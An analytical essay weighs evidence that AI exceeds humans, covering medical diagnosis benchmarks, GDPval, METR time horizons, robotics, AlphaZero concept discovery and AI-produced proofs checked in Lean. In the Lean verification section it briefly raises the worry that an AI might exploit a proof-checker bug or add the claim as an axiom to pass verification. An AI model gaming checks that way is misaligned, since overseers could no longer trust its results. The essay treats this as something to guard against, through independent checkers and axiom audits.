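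On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI system MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) adds that there were 304 journal cases, and that physicians who couldn't look anything up scored only 22% on them. The study's results can therefore be summarized in several ways. MAI-DxO was 3.7 times as accurate as doctors without references, 2.3 times as accurate as doctors with them, and 1.7 times as accurate as doctors on the emergency cases. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) used "more than twice as accurate". For most purposes the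 emergency figure is the most informative, because doctors see far more patients of that kind.

There is also a risk that the journal cases were in the training data, since they are in print. The emergency cases came from American hospital admissions data, so memorization is a less likely explanation for the 80%.

The doctors were internists and general practitioners. 박, citing the technology site TechCrunch, notes that hospitals give such difficult cases to specialists or to teams. MAI-DxO, by contrast, works like a team. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes it as a simulated panel of clinical experts, in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses and test one another's reasoning before settling on an answer. The system also weighs what each test is likely to reveal against its price, and Microsoft estimates the cost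 at a half or a third of that of existing systems.

To show that MAI-DxO diagnoses better than any person, researchers would have to compare its score with that of the best specialist for each case. A score of 83% would be enough if those specialists averaged 70%, but not if they averaged 90%. Each case would have to go to the doctor whom a good hospital would call in, with the same references and freedom to order tests as the system. To compare the system with a hospital, researchers would have to let those doctors confer.

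Diagnosis is also only part of a doctor's skill. The simulation doesn't require calming a frightened child, feeling an abdomen for a lump, or noticing that a patient is hiding how much he drinks. The journal's cases involve unusual diseases that somebody eventually identified, whereas a family doctor spends much of the day deciding that nothing serious is wrong. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study did not establish what happens to patients. A correct diagnosis may come too late to help, or a test may do harm. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients, which could begin to show how they fare.

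*Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (GMJ News, 2026) reports that researchers writing in *Nature Medicine* have asked for standardised tests that reflect the complexity of real clinics before hospitals use such systems. MAI-DxO's results are good evidence that AI can beat a generalist at diagnosis when it has to request the information, but weak evidence about the rest of medicine.

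### Office work that professionals judge

Researchers can test skill at computer work with real tasks instead of simulations. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. The occupations include compliance officers, film editors and real estate brokers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work, and each task requires a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides.

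Another professional in the same field then compares the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and judges whether one is better or the two are equally good. This method works for tasks such as making slides, which rarely have an answer key. It can also show that an AI did better than the human expert.

When OpenAI released the benchmark in September 2025, the best model won or tied slightly under half of its comparisons. By December, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%, and the top model in OpenAI's updated results scored about 74%. Those models are about a year old, so current ones would probably score higher.

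These scores count ties in the model's favour, so a model that only matched the professionals would score above 50% if there were any ties. If a fifth of the comparisons were ties and each side won half of the rest, each side would win or tie 60%. GPT-5.2's score of 70.9% suggests that it was ahead, but by less than if 70.9% were its win rate.

The test also compares the model with whichever professional did the task, who may not be the best in the field. A tennis player who wins 70% of her matches against randomly chosen professionals may lose every match against the champion. To show that a model is better than any person at film editing, OpenAI would have to compare it with the best film editors and find that it won more often than it lost.

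Breadth is easier to establish. Nobody is a good compliance officer, film editor and real estate broker, let alone good at 44 occupations. A model that roughly matches professionals across all of them can very probably do more kinds of desk work well than any one person, even if specialists still beat it in their own fields.

GDPval tests separate pieces of work, though, and a job involves more than that. A social worker's report, for example, depends on visits to the family, and a colleague may ask for unforeseen changes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work and that none met its standard for employees. The six included the two models that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI ability.

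The scoring rule also affects how good the same work looks. GDP.pdf, a separate benchmark despite its name, tests how well models draw conclusions from professional documents totalling 4,592 pages, including their tables and footnotes. Experts wrote 1,275 marking criteria, and a model passes a task only if it meets every criterion for that task. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 33.2%, according to Artificial Analysis. If a task had 13 criteria and a model had a 92% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it would pass about 34% of the time (0.92¹³). So a model can have a low pass rate even if its work is mostly right. Whether that is good enough depends on the job, since in an insurance claim, for example, one overlooked exclusion can ruin the whole claim.

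### How long a task an AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures skill by the length of the tasks that an AI can complete. Its testers first find out how long each task takes a skilled person, then give the task to the AI several times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it would succeed half the time. If *t* is the time a person needs and *h* is the horizon, the fitted curve has the form

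probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. If β were 1, an AI with a four-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon also doesn't mean a model has an even chance at every task of that length. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

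*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

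These long horizons are much less certain than the short ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more in METR's previous set of 228 tasks, and that METR estimated the times for the rest. It put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set, and has since added much longer tasks.

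ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that if METR's human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A 40-hour estimate could then be anything from 17 to 92 hours. METR also averages only successful attempts, and allowing for the failed ones raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

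Doublings of the time horizon also do not all represent the same gain in skill. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks were hardly easier for them than 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took a much smaller gain in skill than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

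The people METR timed were professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They were new to the task, like a contractor on the first day. Someone who had worked on the same project for years might finish much sooner, because she would have the kind of local knowledge Hayek described. METR's tasks are well specified and a computer can mark them, which isn't true of most work.

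The gap between these tasks and ordinary work may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own work. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The tasks differ, so METR's measurements may still be correct. But an AI that can finish a week of well-defined programming can't necessarily do a week of a researcher's work unsupervised.

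METR found a similar weakness when it tested judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programs because a computer can check whether each one runs, but there is no such check for whether a research idea is worth a year's work.

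Even a very long horizon would not show that an AI is more skilled than every person. The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people who can do them, and an AI with a horizon of a week fails at half the tasks that take a skilled professional a week. To show greater skill, the AI would have to succeed more often than the best specialists in each field on the same tasks, including tasks at which most people fail.

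### Robots and hands

AI has achieved the least in physical work. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence tested a robot controlled by its model π0.5 in homes that were not in its training data. The robot put dishes in the sink, picked clothes off the floor and tidied beds. This was an advance because earlier robots mostly worked in rooms where they had been trained. After training in about 100 places, the model did roughly as well in a new home as a version that had also been trained in that home.

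The researchers scored how many steps of each task the robot completed, and did not compare it with a person. A ten-year-old could do all these tasks, so a perfect score would show only that the robot had reached a low human standard. Robots have probably improved since, but showing that they outdo people would require a harder test. Researchers could send a robot and experienced cleaners into the same unfamiliar homes, with the same time and equipment, and ask the owners to judge the results without knowing who had cleaned. To count as more skilled than any person, the robot would have to beat the best cleaners, including at dealing with unexpected messes such as cat vomit on a carpet.

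Surgery shows how narrow success can be. Also in 2025, a team led by researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had clipped and cut the duct and artery of pig gallbladders without a human at the controls, succeeding on all eight it tried. The organs were outside the body, so there was no bleeding or breathing, and the robot was slower than a surgeon. It had learned by imitating recordings of people doing the procedure, not from a surgical textbook, as Ryle would have expected.

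An AI without a body could still contribute to physical work by telling someone what to do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of this with 153 beginners in a laboratory. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

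The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, so the advice may have helped a little. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and today's models are much stronger than those of mid-2025. Still, the models knew far more biology than the beginners, and little of that knowledge improved the beginners' lab work. Collins's laser builders had the same trouble working from published designs. A model explaining how to handle a pipette can't feel how hard the beginner is pressing.

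The trial measured how well people performed with advice, not the AI's own skill. If a beginner with an AI outperformed the best unaided experts, we could say that the pair was more skilled than any person. To credit the AI, we would also need to know how the experts did with the same help.

### Why skill is hard to compare with all of humanity

Everything one person knows can in principle be added to what another knows, but skills are harder to combine. Nobody can build an airliner alone, so a list of what each individual can do would leave it out. Thousands of people build airliners by dividing the work, and they also need factories, suppliers and managers. A comparison with humanity therefore has to include organisations, whose performance depends on much besides their members' skill.

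The number of workers affects the result too. Suppose an AI finishes half of the week-long tasks it attempts and works four times as fast as a person. In a week, a thousand copies could make 4,000 attempts and finish 2,000 tasks, as many as 2,000 people who never fail, though someone would have to check which attempts succeeded. Doubling the number of copies would double the output without making any copy better at the work. But if the copies all fail at the same tasks, as GPT-5 did at a third of METR's tasks, adding more copies won't get those tasks done.

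METR avoids part of this problem by not counting a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could solve them in an hour. It reserves long time horizons for work such as repairing a complicated program, where each repair reveals new faults and the programmer has to remember what they have already tried. This is a sensible way to measure an individual's skill, but much of humanity's advantage comes from splitting up work that looks indivisible, as hospitals do when a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a nurse treat one patient.

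Equipment can change what a system is able to do even when the system learns nothing. An AI that gains control of a laboratory can run experiments it couldn't run the day before, and a surgeon without instruments loses most of her abilities. Running more copies of a program takes only more computing power, but someone has to build each additional robot, so AI may exceed humanity's output in programming long before it does in plumbing.

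Anyone who claims AI is more skilled than all of humanity should therefore name the task, say how much time, money and equipment each side gets, and say who does the physical work. If an AI designs a bridge and ten thousand people build it, the finished bridge is evidence of the AI's skill at design and the people's skill at construction.

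## Testing for knowledge that no human has

Benchmarks with an answer key can't show that an AI knows something no human knows, because whoever wrote the key knows the answers. To get around this, researchers have searched inside a superhuman chess AI for ideas that human players lack, and have given AI systems problems that nobody had solved.

### What only the machine knows

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, write *M* for what a machine knows and *H* for what humans know. This divides knowledge into three parts, shown here with examples from a hospital that uses an AI:

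| Part | Who knows it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *M* ∩ *H* | Both | Measles is infectious |
| *H* − *M* | Only humans | Which patient is afraid of needles |
| *M* − *H* | Only the machine | A pattern in a million X-rays that no doctor has noticed |

An AI can outperform every human and still have nothing in *M* − *H* if, like Deep Blue, it wins by searching faster with rules that people wrote. Schut and colleagues therefore look only for new knowledge and new ways of reasoning with old knowledge, and exclude advantages that come from computing power alone.

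Researchers studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Since it didn't learn from people, it might have found ideas that people had missed. But AlphaZero can't explain its moves, so the researchers had to look for those ideas inside its neural network.

### Finding new ideas in AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, such as "keep the king safe", that one player can pass on to another to help them solve a task. They assume that each concept corresponds to a particular pattern of activity in AlphaZero's network, and that AlphaZero chooses one plan over another because of some concept.

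When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations and settles on the best. The researchers compared the network's activity along the chosen continuation, *z*⁺, with its activity along a rejected one, *z*⁻. They then looked for a set of weights, *v*, that satisfied

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, while using as little of the network as possible. If the plan worked by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They tried the method first on concepts that people had already labelled, such as which pieces are on the board, and it usually found them.

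Most of the patterns they found in this way were useless or already familiar, so they applied several filters:

- **Difficulty.** They used only positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version would be expected to score about 68% against the weaker one, so these positions were hard even for a superhuman player.
- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves for a concept, trained it on examples, and tested it on new positions. To count, the examples had to help more than random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
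- **Novelty.** They recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from games between strong human players. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from the activity on AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Fewer than 2% of the concepts survived both the teachability and novelty filters.

The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's play with human play, which isn't quite the same as human knowledge. A grandmaster may know an idea but avoid it because it is too risky for someone who can't calculate as far ahead as AlphaZero. The sample could also have missed ideas that appear in only a few human games.

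### Teaching four grandmasters

The researchers then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, which is close to the top of world chess. Each player first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

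The percentages below are from the study, and the number of puzzles follows from them:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

In one of the puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it further, which provoked the opponent into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to that square. The pawn move weakened the area around the opponent's king, which let AlphaZero later give up its queen for two less valuable pieces. Provoking a pawn move is an old trick, but Schut and colleagues think the quiet queen sacrifice may be new. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two afterwards. The players called some of AlphaZero's moves "something new"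 and "not natural".

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth grandmaster's improvement came from a single puzzle. One player found AlphaZero's move for one concept before the lesson but missed it in a puzzle on the same concept afterwards.

The study also had no control group, so the players may have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier or because they had got used to the type of puzzle. The researchers could have tested this by giving other grandmasters the same two sets of puzzles, but showing them AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions in between. They did make this kind of comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, and the relevant examples helped it much more than random ones. This makes it more plausible that the concepts helped the grandmasters too, but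 people may not learn in the same way.

The most serious problem for our purposes is that the researchers counted a move as correct only if AlphaZero would have played it. A grandmaster who found a different but equally good move got no credit, and a player could score higher just by learning to predict which moves AlphaZero plays. AlphaZero's moves are probably better in most of these positions, because it is much stronger than any person. But the score measures agreement with AlphaZero, and a test of superhuman knowledge needs some other way to tell which move is better. The researchers could have had a different chess program play out both moves many times and compared the results.

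The study is therefore good evidence that AlphaZero has ideas that are unusual in human chess and that the best players can partly learn. It is weaker evidence that those ideas are both correct and unknown to everyone.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Mathematics has an advantage over chess here, because checking a proof can be far easier than finding it. An examiner can set a problem that no person has solved and still mark the answer. For such a case to show that an AI knew something no human did, it should meet four conditions:

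- People can establish that the answer is true without taking the AI's word for it.
- Nobody had found the answer already, as far as a careful search can tell.
- Someone has stated how much of the work people did.
- The claim has a date, since people may learn the answer soon afterwards.

AI systems produced many candidates in the autumn of 2026. Four of them are:

| Result | In plain words | Released |
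|---|---|---|
| Proof of the Unique Games Conjecture | For many problems of finding the best arrangement, no fast method can guarantee a better approximation than a standard one, on the usual assumptions about computing. | 6 October |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | The count of prime numbers up to any size stays as close to a known estimate as it possibly could. | 20 November |
| New minimum spanning tree algorithm | A computer can find the cheapest way to connect a network in time proportional to the network's size, without making random choices. | 23 November |
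| Disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | Some four-dimensional spaces match a sphere if the match may have creases, but not if it has to be smooth. | 4 December |

The Unique Games Conjecture is the hardest of these to picture. Suppose a hospital wants to split its staff into two teams, separating as many pairs of people who dislike each other as possible. With a large staff, finding the best split could take longer than the age of the universe. A standard method quickly finds a split that separates at least about 88% as many of these pairs as the best one. The conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage, unless every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, which few computer scientists believe. OpenAI released the proof along with hundreds of other results, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The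 Mathocalypse* (2026).

### Checking a proof that nobody has read

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude published their proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean rather than as an ordinary paper. Lean is a language for writing proofs precisely enough that a computer can check them. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more than all the Lean code people had written before.

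*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. It accepts a step only if the rules allow it, whether a professor, a student or an AI wrote the step.

The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is a whole number of at least 3. A careless author might write "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers", but Lean's natural numbers include zero. The statement would then be false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody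 could prove that version, but a different mistake might turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and the kernel would accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

A correct proof may also prove less than the paper's main result. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. One of these papers proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the code covers only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code might have assumed that a computer had checked the proof of the conjecture.

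Xena recommends checking that the formal statement is right, that the code compiles, that it proves that statement, and that the proof is valid. A day after Alpöge's announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that all four conditions held.

The statement was the easy part, because people had already written it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how a project added the statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, the year before anyone had a proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. By contrast, the company Axiom has announced a formal proof of a famous classification theorem in algebra whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them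 all carefully.

Dozens of people then compiled the code. To check that it proved the right statement, volunteers put Mathlib's version of the hypothesis in a separate file and used two programs to compare it with what Alpöge's code proved. Another way to cheat would have been to add the hypothesis itself as an axiom, an assumption that needs no proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, so it is reassuring that other people repeated the work.

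The kernel might also contain a mistake. AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to. Even so, he wrote a new checker and a formal proof that it can never accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is sound. His checker and several others, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

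So people know the hypothesis is true even though, as far as anyone has reported, nobody has read the whole proof. The same approach works for the other two results in pure theory. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has a Lean version, and so does the main result about four-dimensional spheres, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

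Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song checked the spanning tree algorithm in the traditional way, by working through the AI's argument, simplifying it, and writing a paper that other computer scientists can follow. This takes skilled people much longer per page than running a checker, but they also learn why the result is true.

### Whether somebody already knew

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers in which people had already solved them, and Weil withdrew the claim.

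The answers were true and anyone could check them, but the claim failed because mathematicians had known the answers for years. GPT-5 did know something that Bloom did not, and finding forgotten papers is useful. But the fact that Bloom didn't know the answers did not show that no human knew them.

It is hard to prove that no human knows something, because failing to find an earlier solution doesn't show that none exists. Someone may have published the answer in an obscure journal or under a different name, or worked it out and told nobody, like the reclusive Dr. Q. in Bird and Lackey's dispute. A failed search is stronger evidence when the problem has received more attention. Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and few people have worked on some of them, so an old solution could go unnoticed. The Riemann hypothesis, however, dates from 1859 and carries a million-dollar prize. Anyone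 who proved it would have had strong reason to say so, and other mathematicians would have heard.

By this measure, OpenAI's next well-known result on an Erdős problem was much stronger. In May 2026, the company announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart (OpenAI, 2026). Mathematicians had studied the question for nearly 80 years. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who wrote that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close" to the standard of this one.

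The human record can also contain a wrong answer. In another result, an AI discovered a mathematical object that, according to an influential 1996 paper, could not exist. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians now think the paper was mistaken, and that it may be one reason nobody had found the object. As with stomach ulcers, a test graded against the literature would have marked the correct answer wrong.

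Sometimes people already had part of the answer. In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published a method for finding minimum spanning trees and proved that it was as fast as any method could be, apart from a constant factor. They couldn't say how fast that was. But if some method runs in time proportional to the network's size, theirs does too. So the new result shows that people had a method that fast for 24 years without knowing it.

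Other people may also be close to the same result. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that in October, three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone of their own because they had heard rumours of the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. And when Alpöge made his announcement, the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo was working on a separate 940-page attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, which he said had many problems and was far from ready. If he had quietly finished a correct version a month earlier, Claude would not have been the first to know the result.

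### How much of the work people did

If a mathematician has the decisive idea and an AI fills in the routine steps, the mathematician may have known the answer first, or at least why it had to be true. Whether we can call the result machine knowledge therefore depends partly on who did what. A formal proof doesn't record this, and the 17 million lines of Lean would be equally valid whether Alpöge or an AI wrote them.

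For the spanning tree algorithm, the researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The statement is explicit, and it is more credible because the researchers gave up credit by making it. Aaronson discusses the paper in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

The Riemann hypothesis is a less clear case. In the account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he had Claude combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and guided it to the right place to try them on the full problem. He says Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line" and made dozens of suggestions that amazed him, including one he thought would astonish other mathematicians. His timeline begins on 6 October with a result from OpenAI,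 so a rival company's AI also contributed.

One could estimate Alpöge's contribution by testing how far Claude gets without him. In the summer of 2026, a member of Anthropic's staff asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. Claude failed, but it made progress on the related problem of proving what share of these zeros are on the line. Anthropic reports that Claude raised the proven share from 41.6% to 67.2%.

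Alpöge's guidance may explain why the November attempt succeeded after that failure, but other things had changed too. The OpenAI result he built on was not yet public in the summer, and Claude itself may have improved. To separate these causes, Anthropic could give the same model the same published results without a mathematician's help and see whether it still finds a proof. Anthropic would have to keep the finished proof away from the model, which gets harder as mathematicians discuss it online.

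For now, it is safest to say that Alpöge and Claude together found something no human had known, with Claude doing most of the last part. OpenAI presented its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture as the work of its AI. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, indirectly supports this claim. She found that the proof depends on a "completely new bizarre code", unlike the ones researchers had been using, and summed it up as "some alien craziness". An idea so foreign to the field probably did not come from an expert supervising the AI.

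All four results also depend on people in a wider sense, because the models learned mathematics from human writing. The results can still count as new knowledge, since human mathematicians also learn from earlier ones and we say that whoever first proves a theorem has discovered something new.

### What one discovery shows about the total

A single AI solution to an open problem shows that the AI knew something no human did, or in Schut and colleagues' terms, that *M* − *H* was not empty. We can't infer anything from the solution about *H* − *M*, the things that people know and the AI does not.

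Suppose an AI discovers the cause of a disease that no doctor could explain. If it also knows everything that any person knows, it knows strictly more than humanity. If a nurse knows something it doesn't, such as which of her patients is afraid of needles, then the AI and humanity are incomparable. The discovery is consistent with both cases, so it doesn't show which one holds. Neither would a thousand more discoveries, since each would only add to *M* − *H*.

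Showing that *H* − *M* is empty would require checking that the AI knows everything people know, while a single counterexample would show that it isn't. The best models still fail to recall many published facts, and they don't know what is in most people's cupboards. Current AI and humanity are therefore almost certainly incomparable, meaning that neither knows everything the other does, even after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Here a theorem counts as known only once someone has worked it out, unlike in the logicians' definition of pooled knowledge.

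Solving an open problem is also weaker evidence of an AI's general ability if someone picked the problem after the AI had solved it. If, as Tao complained, companies announce only the problems that their systems solve, the discoveries are real but don't show that a model could have solved the problem you care about. The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence because, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI, notes in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, people had named it decades in advance as the result to watch for.

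### After publication

When an AI's discovery is published, people can learn it, and it moves from *M* − *H* to *M* ∩ *H*. This happened quickly for the Riemann hypothesis. According to Alpöge's timeline, he and Claude had a proof of a more general version by 16 November. The public heard on 20 November, and the Lean community certified the proof on 21 November. At most, Claude alone knew the result until Alpöge looked at it, presumably within hours.

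Nobody can give a current example of a fact that an AI knows and no human does, because anyone who knew the example would know the fact too. All the confirmed examples are in the past, so any such claim needs a date. It also needs to name the AI. Aaronson reports that on 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of the same famous conjecture in theoretical computer science, so "the AI that knew it first" could mean either company's model.

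The name "Claude" can refer to copies that know different things. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude put the chance of a solution to the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day period at 0.05%. Claude later said its biggest mistake was not considering that the proof might already exist. The copies of Claude that had worked with Alpöge had produced a proof, but it was in their files, not in the weights that all copies share. A public chatbot asked about a discovery made by another copy may therefore know no more than newspapers have reported.

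Publishing a proof also doesn't pass on everything. People now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not yet why. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the proof, but it grew to more than 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Reading it at 100 pages a day would take almost seven years. The day after OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, Aaronson wrote that humans apparently still understood almost none of the results released with it. Moshkovitz had to ask an AI to explain the claims in parts of the paper.

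The AI may not understand such a proof as a whole either. Claude wrote the 17 million lines in pieces, and the Lean kernel accepted each one separately. Like the crew of the USS *Palau*, the system may have reached the answer without any one part understanding the full argument.

People sometimes catch up. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that human experts had explained an earlier AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. The weaker version confines the zeros to a band around the line instead of placing them exactly on it. Once experts have explained an argument like this to one another, they can use its methods on other problems.

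Skills take even longer to pass on. Downloading a chess program that plays better than the world champion doesn't make anyone a better player. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, the four grandmasters still missed its move in more than half of the new puzzles. So if AI makes discoveries faster than people can absorb them, humanity could end up with long lists of results that it knows to be true but can't explain or extend without help.

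### Checking by experiment

Most knowledge isn't mathematical, and no proof checker can tell whether a drug works. But people can test a claim about the world without being able to come up with it or explain it. Doctors could tell that aspirin relieved pain because patients who took it felt better, and they prescribed it for some seventy years before John Vane discovered the mechanism in 1971.

If an AI proposes a cure for a disease that nobody understands, doctors can test it in a randomised trial, as researchers did with Swanson's suggestion that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease. The doctors don't need to follow the AI's reasoning, because the result is equally convincing wherever the idea came from.

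A successful trial doesn't show that the AI *knew* the cure would work. If it proposed 200 drugs and one succeeded, that one may have been a lucky guess, and the researchers who ran the trials did most of the discovering. The AI has a better claim to knowledge if most of its proposals succeed, or if it stated its confidence in each one in advance and those estimates turn out to be accurate.

A trial also supports only the claim it tests. The AI may be right that a drug works but wrong about why, and the wrong explanation could mislead doctors when they treat a different disease. To test the AI's explanation, researchers need an experiment for which it and competing explanations predict different results.

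### Checking by prediction

Sometimes we can test such knowledge by waiting to see what happens, or by checking records that the AI hasn't seen. In 2018, a team at Google led by Ryan Poplin reported that a neural network could tell men from women by a photograph of the back of the eye. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors knew of no difference that would let them do this, but the researchers could check the network's answers because they knew each patient's sex. This may be the clearest case outside mathematics of knowledge that only a machine had. Publishing the result did not immediately allow doctors to match the network, because they learned that there was a difference but not how to see it.

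Someone has to record an AI's predictions about the future before the outcomes are known. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 apparently healthy patients will have a heart attack in the next year, and an AI names the 20 people it expects to have one. A random list of 20 patients would include an average of 0.4 people who go on to have a heart attack. If 12 people on the AI's list have one, luck is not a reasonable explanation.

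This still wouldn't show that the AI knows something doctors don't. The doctors should make their own list from the same records, and if they get 11 right, the AI's advantage could easily be chance. If the doctors see the AI's list, they may treat the people on it and prevent the heart attacks, which would make a good prediction look wrong, but if the list is kept secret, patients may die who could have been saved. Researchers can avoid this dilemma by using old records, provided the AI hasn't already learned what happened to those patients.

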